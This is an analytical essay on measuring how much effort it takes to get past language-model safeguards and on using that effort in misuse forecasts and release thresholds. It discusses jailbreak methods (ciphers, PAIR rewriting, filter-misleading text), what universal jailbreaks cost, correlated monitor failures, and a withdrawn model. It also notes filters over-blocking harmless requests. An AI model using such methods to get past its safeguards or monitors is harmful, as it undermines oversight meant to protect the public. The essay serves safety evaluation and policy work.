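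The mutual information between a yes/no answer and the rule behind it can't exceed the 1 bit the answer can hold, although Donoway and colleagues claim it can be much larger. A reply can't leak more than 1 bit about a yes/no outcome for the same reason. A single rare answer can give more than 1 bit, but the average can't. An attacker can also choose a revealing question, but the measure doesn't count the information in that choice because in its setup Bob already has the questions.

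The measure also gives little weight to rare knowledge. A fact that matters for 1% of the test questions adds only 1% as much per example as one that matters for all of them, but the rarer fact could be the one step an attacker is missing. The result also depends on the training method, so a better method might need fewer bits.

### How small a change is enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, instead measured the size of the change to the model by training only a small set of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took between a few thousand and tens of thousands of parameters. These counts are upper bounds on the smallest change needed, since a better choice of parameters might do the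 same with fewer.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, the size of a short paragraph of plain text. They probably hold less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or about 200 bits for 100 parameters. That is far too little for a broad skill such as solving mathematics problems, so the model must already have had most of that skill.

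A small change can be hard to find, because training even 100 parameters can still require running the whole model many times. Once found, the change is very easy to share, since someone who already has the model needs only the new values and a list of which parameters to replace.

### Hidden and absent knowledge

These results suggest a way to tell whether a safeguard hides knowledge the model still has or keeps the model from learning it. Hidden knowledge should take few bits to restore, while absent knowledge has to come entirely from the training examples. *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that when a model already had an ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

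The best evidence that prior knowledge causes this difference comes from an experiment by Donoway and colleagues. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in one notation and then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The earlier teaching reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100.

The evidence is much weaker for dangerous knowledge. The experiments cover arithmetic, reading, science questions and reasoning, mostly in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Dangerous projects combine many kinds of knowledge, and a model may have only some of them. It may also work out a missing fact from related ones, so the attacker doesn't have to supply it. Larger models are probably better at this, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that they need proportionally fewer examples to relearn a filtered subject.

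A safeguard that is hard to undo hasn't necessarily removed the knowledge either. The suppression method in *DETER* was about 20 times harder to undo than filtering, which keeps the texts out of training. Missing knowledge alone shouldn't produce such a gap, because a model trained on filtered data never saw the texts. A defence can make a model actively bad at a subject, which may take more training to reverse than ignorance. In the yes/no example, a model that gives every right answer a probability of 1% needs 6.64 bits for the first answer, compared with 1 bit for a model that is guessing.

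An attacker can sometimes easily supply the knowledge a model lacks. The 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* test amount to roughly a gigabyte of text, which anyone can download in minutes if it is public. But if the important facts are secret or scattered, collecting them could take far more effort than training the model on them.

O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could test the distinction by fine-tuning a filtered model and one with circuit breaking on the same biology questions and comparing the excess description length. If the theory is right, the filtered model should need far more bits, even if both score the same before fine-tuning.

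## From attacker effort to forecasts of misuse

A developer who knows that a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours still doesn't know how much harm to expect. A forecast has to combine the seven hours with several other quantities:

expected harm per year = people who would try × share who get past the safeguards × chance that they then succeed × harm per success

The share of attackers who get past the safeguards depends on how much effort that takes and how much they are willing to make. Their chance of success afterwards depends on how useful the model's answers are and what else they have to do. Researchers have measured only some of these relationships.

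| Link | Main evidence | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try | Past attacks, expert judgement | Guessed |
| Effort each would spend | Expert judgement | Guessed |
| Effort a break takes | Testers' hours, queries and spending | Measured, usually as an upper bound |
| Usefulness of the answers | Test scores with and without a jailbreak | Measured, mostly on harmless questions |
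| Remaining steps to harm | A laboratory trial, expert judgement | Mostly guessed |
| Harm per success | Past losses, expert judgement | Mostly guessed |

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could turn testers' hours into an estimate of harm. Their model covers a single route to harm and only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It has these inputs:

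- the number of attempts per year, a
- the average damage from a successful attempt, D
- how long people are willing to work on an attempt
- the chance of success after a given time without the assistant
- the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards
- the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with that assistant, Q
- the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests, E(r)

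Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. Experts estimate the rest, in part from tests of what the model can do.

The calculation has three steps. The developer first estimates the existing risk by averaging the chance of success without the assistant over the times people are willing to spend, then multiplying by a and D. Next comes the effect of the safeguards. A novice with an unrestricted assistant would reach request r after r/Q days, but now also has to spend E(r) on evasion. The success curve therefore shifts to later times:

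p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre is the chance of success with the unrestricted assistant and p_post the chance with the safeguarded one. Finally, the developer calculates the risk from the shifted curve and subtracts the existing risk. The difference is the uplift, the damage per year that the safeguarded assistant is expected to add.

In an invented example, 100 novices a year make an attempt. With an unrestricted assistant, they make three requests a day and finish the work after 90 requests, or 30 days. Without the assistant, the work takes 120 days. Evading the safeguards for all 90 requests takes 20 days in total. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success.

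| | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 20 | 2 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 50 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 30 | 80 | 8 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 6 successes a year to 3.5. Some uplift remains because 20 days of evasion is much less than the 90 days the assistant saves. If evasion took seven hours, hardly anyone would give up. If it took more than 90 days, the formula would give a negative uplift, because the model assumes that novices keep making the same requests even when the assistant slows them down, when in reality many would stop using it.

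Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them cautious. Two assumptions look especially doubtful. The first is that the number of attempts is fixed, although a capable assistant might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. The second is that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, although it might let novices do something they could never do unaided, however long they worked. Clymer and colleagues describe their approach as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

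### How long would attackers persist?

A simpler example shows how the number of potential misusers depends on persistence. Each year there are 1,000 would-be attackers, and a share exp(−t/20) of them will spend at least t hours trying to get past the safeguards, for an average of 20 hours each. If a break takes one hour, 951 of them persist long enough, compared with 135 if it takes 40 hours. If somebody then publishes a jailbreak that takes an hour to use, the number returns to 951.

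The 20 hours is a guess, and other guesses give very different forecasts.

| Average persistence | Attackers left if a break takes 1 hour | Attackers left if it takes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 819 | 0.3 |
| 10 hours | 905 | 18 |
| 20 hours | 951 | 135 |
| 50 hours | 980 | 449 |
| 200 hours | 995 | 819 |

The same 40-hour safeguard stops almost everyone in the first row and fewer than one in five in the last. A developer could not learn which row is right by testing the safeguard more carefully.

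### Shared jailbreaks

A leaked jailbreak matters more the longer it keeps working. If attackers arrive evenly through the year and each leak lasts a month, one leak raises the yearly number from 135 to 203, and four raise it to 407. If the developer fixes every leak within a day, even twelve leaks raise it only to 162. These averages are too low if attackers know that leaks are common and wait for the next one.

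Clymer and colleagues therefore give their hypothetical developer several ways to find leaks early. It pays people who report jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. It also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. These measures are a reasonable answer to public leaks, but they work less well against a jailbreak that circulates in a small private group, because the developer may not discover it for months.

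They also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the level the developer considers acceptable, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. A well-publicised jailbreak could easily change both, and some kinds of harm take days instead of months.

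### Switching to a weaker model

An attacker can choose a less protected model. FAR.AI's random search found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58 each, but found none for two of its competitors. Attackers can also download open-weight models. *Second Key Update*, a November 2025 supplement to the International AI Safety Report, put the best of these less than a year behind the leading closed models (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). If that gap holds, strong safeguards on a closed model delay access to a given ability by less than a year.

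A delay can still be valuable because it gives others time to prepare. A developer can also argue that it should answer only for the harm its own model adds. But in the uplift model, that added harm can shrink even as the danger to the public grows. If a rival releases a poorly protected assistant that cuts the novices' work from 120 days to 60, and 45 of them persist that long, they achieve 4.5 successes without the first developer's model. That developer's uplift then falls from 3.5 to 1.

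### Less labour per break

Hours of persistence are also a less useful measure when software does most of the work. If automation cuts the attacker's own time from 40 hours to four, 819 people persist instead of 135. Bengio and colleagues see some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them. Their main example supports this only weakly, because it concerns a different kind of attack, planting malicious documents in a model's training data.

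Developers can also automate their searches for weaknesses, and OpenAI plans to run its own continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use. This helps if the developer finds the same weaknesses as attackers and fixes them first. Either way, a forecast based on how many hours an attack took last year is probably out of date.

### A few persistent attackers

Averages also obscure the attackers who matter most. Suppose the 1,000 attackers instead include 990 who persist for 10 hours on average and 10 who persist for 1,000 hours on average. Raising the required effort from one hour to 40 cuts the number of attackers remaining from 906 to 28, but almost all of the persistent ten are still among them. If each of those ten is 100 times as likely to cause harm as one of the others, expected harm falls by only 48%, even though the number of attackers falls by 97%.

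One reply is that determined experts gain less from a model because they can already do much of the work. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates that strong AI coaching would double the share of PhD biologists with laboratory experience who could make a virus in a laboratory, from 20% to 40%. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the share would rise from 1% to 11%.

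The reply is less convincing for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones.

### What a jailbreak yields

A jailbroken answer may be worse than the one an unrestricted model would give. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure the loss as

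jailbreak tax = (accuracy of the unrestricted model − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy of the unrestricted model

where the accuracy after the jailbreak covers only questions that the model didn't refuse. A fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%.

Only an expert can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers used harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse biology or mathematics questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to sound dangerous, for example by asking about bombs instead of apples. They also wrote versions about unicorns and other fantasy subjects to check that the strange wording wasn't causing the errors.

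Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The highest values came from PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict its tax, and the tax was no lower for larger Llama models.

Newer results suggest instead that stronger models lose less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, the study tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting.

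The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the disagreement. In the later study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding. Stronger models don't have this advantage when another model has garbled the question while rewriting it.

For a forecast, the best available attack matters more than the average one. One automated method, which adds text that misleads the filter but leaves the question intact, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's filters on three models. It reduced accuracy by less than 5%, while elaborate ciphers that often evaded the filters reduced it by about a third. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of the automated attack that misled the filter more did no more damage to the answers than versions that misled it less.

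The tax is less certain for long projects. In a preliminary test on an agent task, selected jailbreaks reduced the performance of an unrestricted version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Even small losses can compound. If each step of a ten-step project is 7.7% less likely to succeed, and the attacker can't spot and fix mistakes, the chance of completing all ten falls to 45% of its normal value. With a 2% loss per step, it falls only to 82%. But the best jailbreak that OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 had a tax of only 0.7% on long hacking tasks when blocking was off.

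A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five question sets. An attacker who needs the most capable help therefore has a reason to jailbreak the strongest model rather than switch to an older one.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. They tested 28 jailbreaks on only one company's models, using harmless questions, and current filters block most of them. The advice still seems right, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that leaves the model's capabilities mostly intact.

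### Do barriers fail independently?

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the chain, so an attacker who completes one step should still fail at another. With five barriers and a 20% chance of passing each, an attacker passes all five about once in 3,000 attempts if the barriers fail independently. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker finds one jailbreak that defeats all five, the overall chance rises to about 5%, which is 157 times as high.

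OpenAI tries to make failures less correlated by training the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. Its published figures allow a rough test of whether another pair of checks fails independently. A monitor examines both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and OpenAI reports how many high-risk test examples the monitor catches.

| Domain | Missed on the prompt | Missed on the answer | Expected to miss both if independent | Missed overall |
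|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both domains, the system misses about four times as many examples as it would if the two checks failed independently. This assumes that "overall" means at least one check caught the example, which fits the figures. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the same monitor makes both checks and the examples are deliberately hard. The figures don't show how often the monitor fails on the same requests as the model's own refusals. But the model completed long hacking tasks under AISI's universal jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks must have got past all the layers at once, many times in a row.

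Differences between attackers also make barrier failures correlated. Suppose attackers face three barriers, and 90% of them are novices with a 10% chance of passing each barrier, while the other 10% are skilled and have an 80% chance. The average chance of passing a barrier is 17%, and cubing that gives a 0.5% chance of passing all three. The true share who pass all three is 5.2%, because most of those who get past the first two barriers are skilled.

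The argument is stronger for barriers outside the model. A jailbreak doesn't supply materials or laboratory skill, and it doesn't make a company that sells synthetic DNA approve a suspicious order. But even these barriers may weaken together as models improve. Righetti worries, among other capabilities, about models helping to plan an attack, including ways to avoid DNA screening and the police.

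### Forecasts by experts

Righetti estimates the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic from six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack spreads, and the number of deaths. The estimated risk is 0.15% a year without strong AI help and 1.0% with it, if nobody adds further safeguards. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

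The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards is not one of the six quantities. So to use an estimate of that effort, such as seven hours, a developer would first have to guess how it changes the number of people who could make a virus or the number who would try.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

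The safeguards thus removed about 90% of the increase in the experts' forecasts. But the scenario combined protection against jailbreaks with closed model weights and compulsory screening of DNA orders, so the survey doesn't show how much the jailbreak protection contributed. It also doesn't show how the forecast would change if a jailbreak took 40 hours instead of one.

### Forecasts against results

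The nonprofit Active Site tested one part of this chain in a randomised laboratory trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

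| Group | Median forecast of novices who complete all three core tasks | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

Forecasters therefore expected the models to help a great deal, but the trial found no significant effect. That doesn't prove there was none, because the percentages correspond to only about five people in the first group and four in the second. A new calculation from those numbers gives a rough 95% range of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of success rates, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly tripled success. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial.

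Experts have also underestimated AI. Most of those in the earlier survey thought it wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' forecasts were too low for test performance but too high for how much models would help in the laboratory, so there is no simple way to correct them.

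For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues start from records of past attacks and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Nine experts estimated these quantities for one of the nine models. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures at this stage.

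To forecast misuse, a developer has to multiply the measured effort by the quantities the experts disagreed about. If three such quantities are guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the measured effort could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 63, assuming the errors are independent. Measuring the effort perfectly would reduce this only to about 54.

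OpenAI compares one kind of forecast with real use. Before releasing a model, it has the model rewrite the last reply in past conversations and counts how often the new reply breaks OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2. This tests forecasts of how often ordinary use leads to forbidden content, but doesn't measure how much effort attackers need.

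None of these studies compares measured attacker effort, in hours, queries or dollars, with the misuse that followed. Such a comparison may never be possible for the worst harms. At a risk of 1.25% a year, an epidemic would occur about once in 80 years, far too rarely to show whether a safeguard that takes 40 hours to break is better than one that takes an hour.

Developers could check the earlier links sooner, starting with persistence, because their records show how long people who make dangerous requests keep trying after a refusal. If 200 such accounts spend 600 hours trying in total, and 150 give up while the developer bans the other 50, the estimated average persistence is 600/150, or four hours. This assumes that the chance of giving up is the same in every hour and that bans are unrelated to persistence. The estimate would also count someone who switched to another model as having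 given up. Most of the accounts would probably belong to curious people with no harmful plan, so a developer would have to analyse the few serious cases separately.

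## Effort thresholds for release decisions

A release threshold is a minimum level of attacker effort that a developer or government sets before testing a model. "A jailbreak must take at least 80 hours" is too vague to serve as a threshold, because two people could agree on that rule and still disagree about whether a given model meets it. The table shows the missing details for an invented example.

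| What the threshold must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | A skilled tester with an ordinary paid account and no inside knowledge |
| Reproducible test | Find a jailbreak that works on 75% of a fixed set of cyber requests, using stated software and spending |
| Error rate | At most a 5% chance of approving a system that one such tester in ten could break in time |
| Link to harm | Evidence that few would-be attackers persist for more than 20 hours |
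| Safety margin | The test requires 80 hours, four times as long |
| Expiry date | One year after the test |
| Consequence of failing | No general release until the developer improves the safeguards and passes a new test |

The safety margin determines the expiry date. If better attack software halves the effort every six months, 80 hours falls to 20 in a year. If it halves the effort every three months, the margin lasts only six months.

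A low error rate requires many hours of testing. Suppose the chance of breaking the system is the same in every hour of testing. A system that takes 40 hours to break on average would survive a single 80-hour test 14% of the time, and one that takes 160 hours on average would be broken 39% of the time. To meet the 5% limit in the table, 29 testers would all have to fail to break the system, which takes 2,320 hours. A much stronger system, which only one tester in 50 could break within 80 hours, would pass that test only 56% of the time. Using 46 testers and allowing one to succeed raises this to 77% with the same 5% limit, but takes up to 3,680 hours.

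The link to harm is the hardest part to supply, because nobody has measured how long serious attackers persist.

### What companies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, specifies types of attacker but not how many hours, queries or dollars an attack should take. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, they are teams with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make "a strong case" that its safeguards are difficult to get around reliably and for long. The standard for the better-funded teams is that even they would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. The policy does include a number for automated AI research, where one test is whether progress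 in AI has doubled in speed.

Anthropic's plan for its own models includes keeping its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Testers could check this by attacking both with the same methods. But because the standard is relative, the filters would still meet it if new methods broke both within an hour, even though they would give much less protection than in 2025.

Anthropic has weakened the consequence of failing to put adequate protections in place. It originally committed to pause development and deployment in that case, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections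 will set the pace. In August 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, counted eight company policies with conditions for halting development, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not xAI's.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For GPT-5.6, an advisory group received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation before the company decided. OpenAI writes that an attacker should need considerable time and effort to find a universal jailbreak, but doesn't state an amount. The company publishes how robust the model is at different attacker budgets when tested without the filters and monitors that protect the public version. It regards those results as directional rather than definitive.

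xAI has used a number, but of a different kind. An answer rate is the share of restricted requests that a model answers. A limit of 5%, for example, would say little about effort unless the test included jailbreaks and repeated attempts.

According to GovAI, these policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so their wording matters beyond the companies.

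### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with its test results. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or readily discoverable jailbreak of the types it lists reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer can meet the standard with defences its competitors already use.

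The Standard doesn't include a price. Price bands appear only as shading in the cost tables, where under $500 is weak, $500 to $5,000 is moderate and anything higher is strong. A model's band depends as much on the assumed attacker as on the model.

| Model and domain | Attacker screens candidates first | Attacker skips the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical | $102 (weak) | $719 (moderate) |
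| Grok 4.5, cyber | $206 (weak) | $954 (moderate) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical | $307 (weak) | $3,300 (moderate) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | $581 (moderate) | $6,200 (strong) |

The search found universal jailbreaks for eight combinations of model and domain. All eight move up one band if the attacker skips the screen, even though the safeguards stay the same.

When every candidate in a search fails, the band depends on how many were tried. The $14,200 figure came from 1,000 failed candidates. With 300, the same formula would have given about $4,300, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have counted as moderate. More testing justifies more confidence, but the band then reflects the amount of evidence rather than the strength of the safeguards.

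FAR.AI also doesn't link the bands to what attackers can afford. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has up to $30,000, six times the "strong" price of $5,000.

The Standard is more useful for identifying weak models than for approving strong ones. FAR.AI treats failure as proof that a model lacks state-of-the-art security but doesn't treat a pass as proof of safety. Its ranking of the models also stayed the same under every setting it tried.

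*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the Standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely. A purchasing rule would give failure a consequence, but it would need a more precise pass mark, because suppliers could dispute what "reasonable", "readily discoverable" and "reliably" mean.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

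Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Before the release, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

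*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, gives a less reassuring account, citing Anthropic's own documentation of the model: AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

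The government had learned of a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon. CNAS reports that the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

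Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, could produce the same demonstration.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. When the safeguards block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8,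 answers instead.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures from those tests.

### What the 99% measures

A block rate for one known technique doesn't measure the effort of breaking a model, because an attacker can use another technique. Suppose technique A works every time and technique B works on four attempts in five. A new classifier then blocks 99% of attempts with A but has no effect on B. An attacker who knows both techniques now needs only 1.25 attempts on average, up from one.

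An attacker may also be able to repeat the blocked technique until an attempt gets through. Anthropic says the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. That would make repetition less useful, but the claim is about how much harm the replies could do rather than how much effort it takes to get them.

The comparison with other models measures a lack of uplift. The thousands of hours of testing are closer to a measure of effort, but the total doesn't show how long any one person worked or how long AISI's testers needed for each result.

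To measure what the new classifier added, CAISI could have given the Amazon report to two equally skilled groups of testers and asked one to get similar results against the old safeguards and the other against the new ones. If the typical time was one hour with the old version and 30 hours with the new one, the classifier would have added 29 hours of work for attackers who know the report. The test would also have shown whether a small change to the technique was enough to get past the new classifier.

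Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. The testing record supports this, since AISI found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious, in every system covered by its 2025 report. But officials had some reason to be stricter with Fable 5. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the government may not have known how far the jailbreak could extend. A temporary restriction could be reasonable if the government also stated which test would end it. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions such a test.

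### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 nine days after the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. AISI had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. These were broader than the narrow jailbreak Anthropic described, and in that respect more serious. OpenAI still made the model generally available.

OpenAI gives several reasons for releasing the model besides the testers' inside access and its fixes for the jailbreaks they reported. The new cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and the company can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. OpenAI also found the model better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders secure their systems while they still have that advantage.

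The benefit to defenders could justify a release even if the safeguards added little to an attacker's effort. But OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as High, and it relies on safeguards to reduce the risk at that level.

GPT-5.6 would have failed an 80-hour threshold for testers with inside access. We don't know whether it would have failed the same threshold for testers with ordinary accounts, because AISI's tests don't show how long such a person would take. A rule that doesn't specify the testers' access could therefore support either releasing the model or withholding it.

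The two companies' models also differed in capability and in when the jailbreak became known, so treating them differently wasn't necessarily inconsistent. But neither company's published criteria show how much such differences should count.

### Grading jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The total of four scores gives a level from 0 to 4:

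- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain it

The last two roughly correspond to the effort of reusing a jailbreak and the effort of finding one. A public technique scores highest for availability, while one that takes months of specialist work scores zero.

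If a jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, its level is 0 whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably be level 0. A jailbreak's level can also fall as existing tools improve. In one of the draft's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but would be level 0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

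Adding up the scores lets a jailbreak's difficulty offset its danger. A jailbreak that gives expert help with many kinds of attack gets a lower total if it takes months to find, although a well-funded team may be able to search for that long. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it.

CNAS proposes a similar assessment for the US government, which would include whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also on long agent tasks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Depending on the severity, the response would range from fixing the flaw to restricting access to verified users or withdrawing the model. A process like this could have given officials more options in June. But it begins only after somebody has found a jailbreak, so it can't replace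 testing before release.

### Would numbers improve decisions?

Numerical measures of attacker effort can make models comparable. FAR.AI notes in its announcement that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether they are good enough. Running the same attacks on four companies' models revealed differences that comparisons within one company could not. However, the results apply only to those attacks, as FAR.AI's and AISI's contrasting findings for GPT-5.6 show.

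A numerical threshold also makes failure harder to dispute. A company can nearly always argue that it has minimised a risk sufficiently, but it can't claim that a safeguard broken in seven hours meets an 80-hour threshold. However, a company that sets its own threshold can also lower it or replace the test. An outside body could prevent this if it has skilled testers and the power to delay a release.

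In the Fable 5 dispute, an agreed threshold would have given both sides something to check. They could still have disagreed about whether the jailbreak was broad enough to count, so the definition of success matters as much as the number of hours.

One objection is that developers will prepare for the test. Timm and colleagues even suggest that developers use their method to produce training data. Training on this data should improve protection against common jailbreaks, which is the purpose of the Standard, but later scores on the same techniques would overstate protection against other techniques. FAR.AI has kept some attacks out of its test and plans to update it. Keeping attacks secret makes them harder to train against, but it also makes the test harder to reproduce, so an independent body would need to hold the attacks and run the test for everyone.

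Results can also go out of date quickly. According to CNAS, AISI introduced a more powerful automated attack method in February 2026, only a month after Anthropic reported the 1,700-hour test of its improved filters. A major new attack method should therefore trigger a retest, even if the earlier result has not reached its expiry date.

A precise threshold can imply that attacker effort is known more precisely than it is. Rounding results to "hours", "days" or "weeks" helps, but systems near a boundary will still pass or fail partly by luck. A developer could exploit this by repeating the test. A system that takes 40 hours to break on average has a 14% chance of surviving one 80-hour test, but a 52% chance of surviving at least one of five. The rules should therefore count every test, including failed ones.

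The most practical objection to a threshold based only on effort is that it would reward a developer for blocking every question about computer security, including those from legitimate users, because this raises the attacker's effort. Fable 5 already blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because Anthropic deliberately gave its filters a wide safety margin. Even a small error rate affects many people when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one it could stop.

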